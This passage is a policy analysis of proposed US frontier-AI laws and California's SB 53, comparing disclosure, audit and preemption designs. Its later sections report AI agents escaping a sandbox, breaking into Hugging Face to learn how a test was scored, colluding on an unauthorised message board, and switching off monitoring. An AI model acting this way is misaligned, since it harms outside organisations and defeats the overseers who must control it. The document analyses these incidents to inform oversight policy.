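The yearly auditor would check whether a developer follows its own framework, as in Illinois. Unlike Illinois, the federal government would set minimum requirements for the framework, so a developer could not pass the audit with a framework that contains no commitments. The under secretary could also prescribe the format of reports and the standards for justifying redactions. The under secretary could use that power to create a standard question set, but the bill does not require it.

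The licensed verifier would have the harder job of judging whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and could see unredacted records at any time. Suppose a developer expects its model to save 100,000 lives a year through medical research, and the verifier estimates a 1% yearly chance of an accident that kills a million people. The expected loss is 10,000 lives a year, so the model passes, although few people would knowingly accept that risk. The calculation also depends heavily on the developer's forecast of the benefits, which is the easiest number to inflate.

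The bill does give verifiers a reason to be strict. A verifier would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient fix that the developer ignored. Fathom, a group that supports the bill, argues that competing verifiers who are accountable for real-world results can adapt faster than fixed rules. But developers would choose their own verifiers, and X's change of auditor in Europe suggests that some would look for a lenient one. The threat of losing a licence is also weakest for rare disasters, because a lenient verifier could collect fees for years before one happened.

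Under the bill, the public would see the frameworks, the transparency reports and a redacted copy of each audit. Officials would also receive the incident reports and the reports on risks from internal use, and verifiers would submit their assessments through a secure channel. The bill defines incidents more broadly than California does. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model would count even if nobody was hurt, so a case like the Hugging Face attack would be much more clearly reportable.

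If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the secretary of commerce could suspend its development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, with a hearing, court review and a report to Congress. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on those grounds. An administration could perhaps still act on other grounds, such as export control, which the Commerce Department used against Anthropic in June.

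### What OpenAI and Anthropic asked for

On June 2, OpenAI published a blueprint for federal law that would require a government evaluation before each release, public frameworks and transparency reports, and a yearly audit. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a provision-by-provision critique for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) finds that most of the difficult work remains undone. The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, would carry out the evaluation but could not block a release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead, so the strength of the requirement would depend on the centre's staffing.

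OpenAI's blueprint would let companies make "appropriate redactions to protect security, trade secrets, and proprietary information". Khan points out that these categories could cover almost anything, and that an auditor who checks compliance with a framework does not check whether a report is complete. She suggests fixed fields for the reports, a set schedule, someone to settle disputes over redactions, and a full confidential copy for a regulator. These additions would bring the proposal close to a standard question set with public and confidential tiers.

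OpenAI also wants companies to report their progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. There is no agreed way to measure this progress. The blueprint would have CAISI develop a method with the companies it is measuring, which would give those companies a chance to favour measures that make them look good.

Eight days later, Anthropic published a plan modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration's approval of aircraft. The government could block a model that failed its tests or reverse a release. This is a major shift from the company's 2025 proposal, which opposed rigid government standards, because the tests would need a pass mark. The plan also relies less on disclosure, since officials would have their own evidence.

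### ARI's blueprint

ARI's own blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, comes closer than any of these plans to standard, audited answers in two tiers. Rocco's *Americans for Responsible Innovation Releases Framework for Federal AI Governance* links the blueprint's timing to the cyber incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The blueprint covers developers that have trained or begun training a model with at least 10^26 operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. It has no revenue test, so it would cover developers that meet these thresholds even if they have no revenue.

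| | FRONTIER Act | OpenAI's blueprint | ARI's blueprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| What developers answer | Framework, report on each model, incidents, risks from internal use | Framework, report on each model, progress towards self-improvement | Framework, test results, regular risk reports, incidents, quarterly filings on automated research |
| Who checks | Auditors, plus licensed verifiers for the very large | Auditors, plus CAISI before release | Government examiners, perhaps joined later by accredited verifiers |
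| What the public sees | Framework, model reports, redacted audit | Framework and model reports, with broad redactions | Framework, test results, risk reports, summaries from one category of the filings |
| What only officials see | Incident and internal-risk reports, verifiers' full assessments | Largely unspecified | The full quarterly filings |
| Who can stop a release | Secretary of commerce, in an emergency | Nobody | Senior officials for 72 hours, then a court |
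| State law | Overrides state rules on the same subjects | Overrides state rules on the same risks | States may go further |

A regulator would set minimum standards for every framework in five areas: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, automated AI research, manipulation, and models that act outside human control. The required margin of safety could not fall from one review to the next. This would keep developers from quietly dropping promises, as several have done with their promises to pause.

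Government examiners would work with each developer continuously, as the Federal Reserve's teams do with the largest banks. They would check whether the developer follows its framework and whether the framework meets the federal minimum. If a competent private market develops, accredited verifiers could take over much of the compliance work, but the government would still judge adequacy. In the final phase, the developer and the government would each choose a verifier to examine each risk area. Developers' fees would pass through a fund run by the regulator, and a large difference between the two verifiers' findings would trigger a review. This is the closest of the American proposals to the arrangement that made pollution auditors in Gujarat more truthful.

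Examiners can still be slow to act on what they find, as they were at Silicon Valley Bank. ARI's design would reduce that danger a little by making the frameworks and test results public, which would give outsiders some basis for questioning the examiners' work.

### Quarterly filings on automated research

ARI proposes a separate reporting scheme for the automation of AI research because such automation could speed up every other danger and outpace the standards cycle. Each quarter, every covered developer would report the same kinds of figures for four categories of research work. Developers would also have to report any material change within four business days of discovering it. The scheme is modeled on the quarterly and sudden-event reports that US companies file for investors.

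The filings would be based on measures that others can check, mainly the share of computing that AI systems use for autonomous work in each category. Companies' own estimates, such as the number of researchers whose work the AI replaces, could only supplement these measures. Each filing would also include the share of autonomous outputs that a person examined and whether human oversight was meaningful. That would depend on whether people can step in before the work goes into use, have enough time and information to assess each action, and keep real control over decisions.

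Nearly all of this would be confidential. Developers would publish summaries only for the safety, evaluation and oversight category, which ARI considers less commercially sensitive and more useful to the public than the rest. The government would also publish a yearly report combining the companies' figures.

### An invented filing

Suppose a developer uses 100 million chip-hours for research in one quarter, and AI agents run 40% of that without a person directing them. The agents produce 500,000 outputs, such as changes to code and results of experiments. People examine 2% of them. The filing might break down like this:

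| | Safety, evaluation and oversight | The other three categories | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research computing (chip-hours) | 10 million | 90 million | 100 million |
| Run autonomously | 6 million (60%) | 34 million (38%) | 40 million (40%) |
| Autonomous outputs | 40,000 | 460,000 | 500,000 |
| Examined by a person | 2,000 (5%) | 8,000 (1.7%) | 10,000 (2%) |

The public would get a summary of the safety column, and at best would learn from it that AI ran 60% of the computing for the company's safety work and that staff examined 5% of the results. This is useful to know because it means that models do much of the checking of other models. But the public would not see the 40% or the 2%, and the 5% makes the company look more careful than it is overall. Unless the rules required numbers, the public might read only that "staff review a sample of automated safety work".

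The regulator would see the whole table, the company's account of its oversight, and the earlier filings. If the previous quarter's filing had shown an autonomous share of 25% and a review rate of 6%, an official could ask why people were reviewing less as the autonomous share rose. The official could also compare the figures with those of other developers.

An examiner could check the company's figures against its records. The computing cluster's logs should show the 40 million chip-hours, and the review system should show who examined each of the 10,000 outputs and for how long. If half of the reviews lasted less than ten seconds, the true review rate is closer to 1%. At an hour each, 10,000 proper reviews would occupy about 21 people for the quarter, and reviewing every output would take more than 1,000 people. The company therefore fails the part of the oversight test that requires people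 to have time to assess each action.

A 2% review rate does not prove that the research is unsafe. If staff chose outputs at random, 10,000 reviews would give them a very good estimate of how often the agents make ordinary mistakes, but staff would have at most a 2% chance of catching a single flaw that a model had planted.

### Better figures without better safety

The company could raise its review rate to 20% by bundling ten small changes into each output. It would then have 50,000 outputs instead of 500,000, and its staff would still examine 10,000. But each reviewer would have to read ten times as much in the same hour.

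A company could also lower its reported autonomous share by requiring an employee to click a button before each run, then arguing that a person had directed the work. Or it could count a 60-million-chip-hour training run started by staff as research, which would reduce the share from 40% to 25% without changing what the agents do. The figures can mislead in the other direction too, because a developer that adds automated monitoring of its agents will report more autonomous computing.

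ARI leaves measurement rules to the regulator, and much would depend on them. The regulator could define an output as the smallest change the company's systems log, require totals as well as percentages, and ask for the median time per review. It would also have to keep those definitions stable, because a change of method could look like a change in the company. An examiner could catch most of the tricks above with access to the logs, but not from the filing alone.

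The rule on sudden changes also has a gap. If a developer discovered on a Monday that its autonomous share had jumped from 40% to 60%, it would have to file by Friday. The blueprint describes these filings as covering gains in automation, so it is unclear whether a company would have to file if it kept the same agents but cut human review from 2% to 0.2%, which might matter more for safety.

Knowingly false statements and missing records would bring penalties, but a truthful answer alone would not. This protects candour, but a truthful answer could still harm the company. Automated research is one of the five areas that every framework must cover, so a filing could reveal that the developer had passed a threshold and failed to respond.

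### Secrets and newcomers

A central collection of these filings would interest foreign spies and competitors. ARI would exempt trade secrets from public records requests and protect the filings according to their sensitivity. The exemption would not stop hackers. Leaving the underlying records with developers, for examiners to consult when necessary, would offer better protection. Hackers who broke into the regulator's systems would learn how far each company had automated its research, which is commercially valuable, but would not get the models or the code.

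Under the Great American AI Act draft, any state attorney general could choose to receive all the non-public information from the reports, audits and verification, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions*. This would prevent a passive federal administration from hiding a warning. It could also create dozens of extra copies, which would make a leak more likely, and most state offices have little need for a developer's technical details. Sending attorneys general the conclusions and letting them inspect the rest in a secure federal office would keep most of the benefit.

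Even the yearly combined figures would let a developer learn something about its rivals. If five developers reported an average autonomous share of 30%, the company at 40% could work out that the other four averaged 27.5%. That seems a minor loss of confidentiality in return for the only industry-wide number the public would have.

Critics also worry that such rules protect the biggest companies. Khan compares the audits and evaluations in OpenAI's plan to a tollbooth that a start-up reaches just as it tries to enter the frontier. Audit costs are fairly low relative to the federal thresholds. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a moderate audit costs $1 million or more a year, which is about 1% of the $100 million in yearly training costs at which ARI's rules begin. For a company at the FRONTIER Act's lower spending threshold, three such audits would cost about 0.3% of what it had spent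 on AI.

Large companies benefit more from their influence over the questions. They employ the experts a regulator would consult, and their current practices are the obvious model for any standard. Under ARI's proposal, developers would give advice but the regulator would decide. Khan observes that because there are only about five frontier laboratories, government assessors could be faster and more independent than a new private industry. Newcomers would still fare better with published questions than they do under the current federal review.

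### The fight over state law

The FRONTIER Act is meant to set one national standard in place of what Congressman Jay Obernolte's office calls a patchwork of state regulations. It would stop states from imposing new duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports. According to the bill's official summary, this clause targets statutes such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. States could still protect minors, regulate how businesses use AI and apply their general laws.

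The June draft was vaguer. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" those three laws, but listed only two other laws, both Californian, as ones it would override. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the wording could override all three. The override would have ended after three years, forcing Congress to return to the subject. The summary of the FRONTIER Act mentions no such limit.

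One of the two California laws on that list was AB 2013, the law on training-data summaries that xAI challenged in court. One proposal in Congress would therefore abolish a public answer that another, H.R. 8094, would require in much the same form nationally.

The patchwork of state laws is hardly a burden yet, because the three laws are so alike. The sponsors have a better case if states start to diverge, for example if California passes a bill to place auditors inside AI companies. Their bill would also improve on the state laws in some respects, with minimum requirements for frameworks, a wider definition of an incident, and fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, whereas California's maximum applies once per violation.

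Timing is a more serious problem. Khan warns that if Congress overrides state laws before the federal system works, neither will apply for a period. Under the FRONTIER Act, large developers would have a year after enactment to publish a framework and hire an auditor. If the override took effect at once, a developer that must follow a published framework in California today could go up to a year without one. Congress could avoid this by keeping each state duty in force until its federal counterpart begins.

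Chip Roy, a conservative Republican in the House, called overriding state law a "non-starter". Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and the Institute for Family Studies wrote to Senate leaders in September to ask them not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal ones.

Under the compromise in ARI's blueprint, a developer that obeys the federal rule would satisfy a state rule only if the federal rule covers the same conduct and protects people at least as well. States could still demand more. Illinois already has a similar clause for its own law. Companies would have less certainty, because someone would have to decide which of two differently worded rules is stricter. But the arrangement would avoid a gap in the rules and let a state try a question that Congress had not considered. The whole federal scheme would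 expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

### Disclosure and limits

The coalition also argues in its letter that transparency from companies is not enough unless Congress adds binding federal standards. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports a similar complaint from a safety group, which said the June draft did too little to counter the dangers of advanced AI. The fear is that Congress will pass a disclosure law, override the states, and consider the matter settled.

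Some senators want more than disclosure. In September negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). In October Senator Maria Cantwell proposed mandatory safety standards and continuous independent testing (Stiffler, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI*). Her plan was a set of principles rather than a bill.

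The coalition is right that a disclosure law alone would leave officials unable to act on an alarming answer. A regulator with no other powers could read in the invented filing that people examined 2% of the outputs, but could do nothing about it. The FRONTIER Act and ARI's blueprint avoid this problem by combining disclosure with minimum standards and emergency powers, but H.R. 8094 is more open to the objection.

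Limits on automated research, however, are hard to define. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, is sceptical of new AI rules in general and asks what a ban on recursive self-improvement would prohibit. It might cover a coding agent that improves a training pipeline, or only an agent that runs experiments and picks the best results. A legislature would have to draw that line before it could enforce a ban. A regulator can ask what share of research computing runs without human direction, and how much of the work a person examined, without deciding where self-improvement begins. A few years of answers would also help legislators decide where to draw the line.

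## What disclosure had produced by December 2026

By December 2026, Congress was debating federal rules, and California's SB 53 had been in force for eleven months. Developers had published safety documents under the law, and one had been publicly accused of breaking its own framework. The year's best-known safety failure, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, came to light because Hugging Face noticed the attack.

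### Frameworks and model reports in the first year

The leading developers already published safety frameworks and system cards, so SB 53 changed less for them than for a company that published nothing. Anthropic issued a framework written for the law in December 2025, shortly before it took effect, and kept the framework somewhat separate from its older safety policy. At first readers could not easily download the document or copy its text, which made it harder to compare companies. OpenAI released a system card with its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026.

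Two companies' documents are too few to show how well developers complied as a group. Nobody appears to have published a list of the covered developers or checked each one's documents against the law's ten topics. SB 53 does not require companies to register with the state, and outsiders often have to guess how much computing power went into a model. A company with no framework on its website may be breaking the law or may fall below a threshold. The students who looked for New York City's hiring audits had the same difficulty.

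The existing scorecards do not measure whether developers' reports under SB 53 are timely and complete. The Future of Life Institute's July index grades safety practices in general, and the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index came out before SB 53 took effect. A researcher could easily check timeliness by comparing each model's release date with the date of its report. Checking completeness would take more judgement, because a developer can address a required topic with one vague sentence.

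Outsiders know even less about redactions. Developers must describe what they remove from a published document. A researcher could collect and compare these descriptions, but nobody seems to have done so. The state cannot easily learn more, because developers keep the unredacted texts. The public also does not know whether any company reported a safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services (OES) in 2026, because the office's yearly summaries start in 2027.

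### The complaint about an OpenAI coding model

The first prominent allegation under SB 53 came within six weeks. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the model was the company's first to reach the "high" level of cybersecurity risk. The framework calls for special measures at that level to guard against an AI that deceives its developer, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project saw no sign that OpenAI had put them in place.

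OpenAI replied that the framework requires those measures only when a model both poses high cyber risk and has long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the system card. Its proxy tests had found no long-range autonomy in the model, and its internal experts agreed, but it admitted that it had no definitive way to measure that ability. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, wrote that the text did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

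OpenAI treated its uncertainty about cyber capability and long-range autonomy in opposite ways. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex* system card, the company explains that it had no definitive evidence of high cyber capability but took precautions because it "cannot rule out the possibility". It had no definitive test for long-range autonomy either, but it accepted the proxy results and did not take the extra measures. There may be a good reason for the difference, and an auditor could have asked for it, along with the proxy results.

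OpenAI could also have easily avoided the dispute by rewriting the ambiguous passage before the release, which SB 53 allows. Instead it explained what the passage meant in a document released with the model. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets".

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No public action over the model appears to have followed by early December. Disclosure made the accusation possible, because the Midas Project compared two documents that OpenAI had published. Settling the accusation would take the test records or a ruling on what the framework meant.

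### Promises that developers weakened

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) makes a broader charge in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, claiming that all three leading developers have "walked back or worked around" their safety promises in the past two years. ARI does not name the three companies there, quote their frameworks or give an example. Later, it words part of the charge more cautiously, writing that developers have "allegedly reinterpreted" requirements they set themselves.

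The Future of Life Institute found from public documents that four developers had weakened or dropped their promises to pause, which supports the claim that developers walked back commitments. The evidence that companies worked around their commitments is weaker. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex fits the description, but it involves only OpenAI, which rejects the accusation.

A company can become more transparent by weakening a promise. If it never intended to pause while its competitors went ahead, saying so gives the public a more accurate picture. Readers need the old and new versions and the company's reasons for the change to tell an honest correction from a retreat. SB 53 should make that easier for changes from 2026 onward, because it requires large developers to give their reasons for any material change. It does not require them to explain earlier changes, which are part of the record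 ARI complains about.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes how the July attack began. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. It kept the models in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only route out was an internal service that fetched software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service, then moved through OpenAI's research network to a computer with internet access. They reasoned that Hugging Face might store the answers to the test, and broke in with the help of stolen credentials.

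Hugging Face found that the intruders had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The company detected the attack and stopped it without OpenAI's help.

According to California Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI had assured the public before the attack that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in sandboxes strong enough to hold them. Bonta alleges that in the weeks before the attack the company ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources. Other states' attorneys general had raised a similar concern in August in their *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), which quotes a press report that in some earlier tests "monitoring systems had been disconnected".

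If these accounts are right, OpenAI's general assurances gave readers a false sense of how well it controlled its experiments. A standard question asking how often a model had left its sandbox in the past year, and how long the company took to notice each time, would have been harder to answer with an assurance.

The public and the states learned about the attack in stages. Several of the later dates come from announcements by the attorneys general of Iowa (*Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026), Alabama (a notice, 2026), and California (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

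| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July 16 | Hugging Face describes a breach by what looks like an AI agent |
| July 20 | OpenAI discloses a separate case, in which an unreleased model escaped its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces that its own models attacked Hugging Face |
| August 3 | Iowa's attorney general announces a joint demand for transparency from 15 states |
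| August 24 | Alabama announces a subpoena to OpenAI |
| August 26 | OpenAI publishes a report on the incident |
| September | California announces a formal investigation |
| September 30 | California serves its subpoena |
| November 16 | California sues |

It is less clear when Californian officials first heard of OpenAI's part in the attack. KQED reported that OpenAI told Bloomberg it had been in contact with law enforcement and other authorities. Bonta said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarizes a Politico report. Neither statement gives a date, so officials may have known before July 21 or may have learned when the public did.

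### Whether the law required a report

KQED concluded that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack. The law counts a loss of control as an incident only if it causes death, injury or a catastrophe, and nobody reported any of those. Legislators narrowed some of the incident categories to cases of actual harm late in the bill's passage, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

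KQED's other reason, that the law excludes safety evaluations like OpenAI's, is more doubtful. SB 53 also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, and it exempts only tests designed to provoke that behaviour. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, not whether the models would deceive the company. If the agents hid from the company's monitors that they had escaped, a prosecutor could argue that the exemption does not apply. The state would still have to show that the deception revealed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and OpenAI could respond that agents looking for test answers posed no such risk.

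A developer therefore has 15 days to decide whether an incident fits a definition that can be read two ways, and it has a strong incentive to choose the reading that doesn't require a report. State Senator Scott Wiener, the law's author, told KQED that he still thinks the law is strong but doesn't consider the work finished.

The narrow definition also makes it impossible to compare companies. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly disclosed containment failures. Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and xAI had reported none. They may have had no such failures, missed them, or chosen not to disclose them.

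### What METR's investigation added

In August, the evaluation organisation METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. It found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI believed were isolated from one another were communicating on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored, rather than to steal the answer keys.

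Hugging Face had concluded from its own investigation that the intruders wanted the answers to a cybersecurity test. The motive affects how a developer should respond, because moving answer keys out of reach might stop agents that want the answers, but agents that want to know how a test is scored would still have a reason to probe any system connected with the scoring. METR's count implies that some 500 agents used the message board without taking part in the attack, and a monitor that watched only for attacks on outside companies would have missed them.

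Hugging Face could hardly have learned about the message board from its own logs. No California rule required OpenAI to let an outsider investigate, and another developer could have refused.

METR has told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or try to restrain those models with written instructions, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026). Outside tests have also found gaps in one developer's internal monitoring.

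### California's lawsuit

On November 16, California Attorney General Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. He alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its internal policies, misled the public about its precautions and obstructed the state's investigation.

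The title of the complaint cites two California statutes. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the other statute concerns public nuisances, meaning interference with rights that a community shares. The title does not cite SB 53, but SB 53 could still play a part in the case, because a plaintiff can treat a breach of another statute as an unlawful practice under the Unfair Competition Law.

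A prosecutor has practical reasons to prefer the older laws. SB 53 provides for a fine when a company breaks its published framework or makes a misleading statement about catastrophic risk. Under the older laws, Bonta can ask a judge to order changes in how OpenAI develops its models and to make the company give up profits from the alleged violations. The complaint also refers to OpenAI's internal policies, whereas SB 53 binds a company only to the framework it has published.

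The civil penalty is small, at $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted 80 lapses as one violation each by two defendants, the total would be $400,000, less than half of SB 53's maximum for a single violation. The total could be far larger if the court counted a separate violation for every user who relied on a misleading statement.

The state learned most from the number of incidents. According to Xinhua, OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but it acknowledged more than 80 to investigators. At least 53 were therefore unknown to the public. The count doesn't measure severity, because fetching a forbidden web page and attacking a hospital would each count as one incident. But some of the cases in the complaint sound serious, including unauthorised access to foreign government databases of health information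 and an attack that gained administrator access to OpenAI's critical systems.

Bonta's office says it could not get the details it needed to separate minor incidents from serious ones. OpenAI allegedly answered the office's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages that had gone to outsiders and described selected incidents in general terms. If so, even a state with the legal power to demand answers had not obtained a full list of incidents four months after the attack.

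OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the state was singling the company out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also said that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the attorney general. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

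The case may also affect how candid developers are. Bonta's evidence against OpenAI includes the company's own disclosure in October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. It also includes research OpenAI published a month later, which found that more capable models are harder to supervise. A competitor's lawyers could conclude that it is safer to publish less. They could also conclude that it is safer to publish more, since Bonta's complaint about deception rests on the gap between what OpenAI said and what it knew. A legislature could reduce the incentive to publish less by protecting prompt and accurate incident reports from use as evidence of fault, while leaving false statements open to prosecution.

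### The Carnegie report

Six days before the lawsuit, the Carnegie Endowment published *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a guide to carrying out SB 53 and similar laws. It presents the law as a way out of a dilemma for legislators, who may entrench bad rules if they act too early and leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. Under the law, developers disclose evidence about risks and precautions, the government checks it, and later policy can build on what both have learned.

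By that standard, how officials apply the law matters as much as its text. Singer and colleagues single out three early choices for California: which companies to cover, how detailed the frameworks should be, and how to prioritise incident reports. They want the state to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, strengthen the organisations that can evaluate models and assess companies, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

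The Hugging Face case supports the concern about incidents, because the law might not have required anyone to report it to the state's emergency office. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex is an argument for more detailed frameworks. If OpenAI's framework had specified which tests would establish long-range autonomy and what score would trigger the extra measures, the Midas Project and OpenAI would have had much less to argue about. But a developer that writes down exact thresholds is easier to catch in a breach, so it may set them high. The OES cannot prevent this because it has no power to set minimum thresholds.

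The first year fell short of Singer and colleagues' claim that the approach "empowers government bodies to verify industry claims". SB 53 appoints no auditor, and Bonta's office had to rely on its general investigative powers, with poor results by its own account.

The report's contributors have first-hand knowledge of the subject, and some have ties to the parties. Singer also worked on the California report that first proposed "trust but verify". Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the writers, has since joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, an adviser to the project, has joined OpenAI. Michael Chen, another writer, now works at the OES. The office therefore has at least one person who has studied the law closely, but it would need many more to judge a developer's account of its monitoring systems.

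### Effects on government, companies and harm

There is good evidence that disclosure laws lead at least the leading developers to publish documents, though most of them had published similar ones before. Anthropic's framework for SB 53 is the clearest example of a document that probably would not exist without the law.

Most of the evidence that government learned something new comes from the attorney general's investigation. The 53 or more additional incidents are new information, but OpenAI disclosed them to investigators after a public scandal, not in a routine filing. SB 53's own confidential channel may have worked better than outsiders can tell. Large developers must send the OES summaries of any catastrophic risk assessments of their internal use of models, normally every three months, so the office could have had two from OpenAI by July. Legislators could ask the office whether it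 did and whether either summary mentioned agents escaping from tests, and it could answer yes or no without revealing secrets.

OpenAI did change its conduct. In August it said it was building more isolated sandboxes, restricting internet access and tightening control of its model weights (Lecher, 2026, *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI*). It was also using more computing power to monitor its models' chains of thought, the reasoning they write out as they work. But it had just suffered an embarrassing failure and 15 states were demanding answers, so it might have made the same changes without a disclosure law. Its announcement also does not prove that the new safeguards work.

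Nobody seems to have made the comparison needed to isolate the effect of SB 53. There are too few frontier AI companies for a study like the one of the 1964 securities law, and the largest are also subject to European Union rules. Comparing topics within each company would be more practical. For example, SB 53 requires developers to describe how they secure unreleased model weights, but not how much energy they use. If the same companies became more open about the required topics after January 2026 but not about the others, the law would be a likely cause. A similar comparison of practices would be harder because it would need an auditor's records from before and after that date.

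No evidence yet shows that disclosure has prevented harm from frontier AI, and the number of reported incidents is a poor measure of whether it has. Suppose a developer has 100 sandbox escapes in one year, and detects and reports 30 of them. The next year, better controls reduce the escapes to 60, and better monitoring catches 48. Reported escapes have risen by 60% even though actual escapes have fallen by 40%. A regulator could partly correct for this by having an auditor stage a known number of escapes and record how many the developer detects.

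A fall in incidents after 2026 could make disclosure look more effective than it was, as the fall in illness did after Los Angeles introduced restaurant grades. If OpenAI reports fewer escapes in 2027, the cause may be SB 53, the lawsuit or the new sandboxes, or 2026 may simply have been an unusually bad year.
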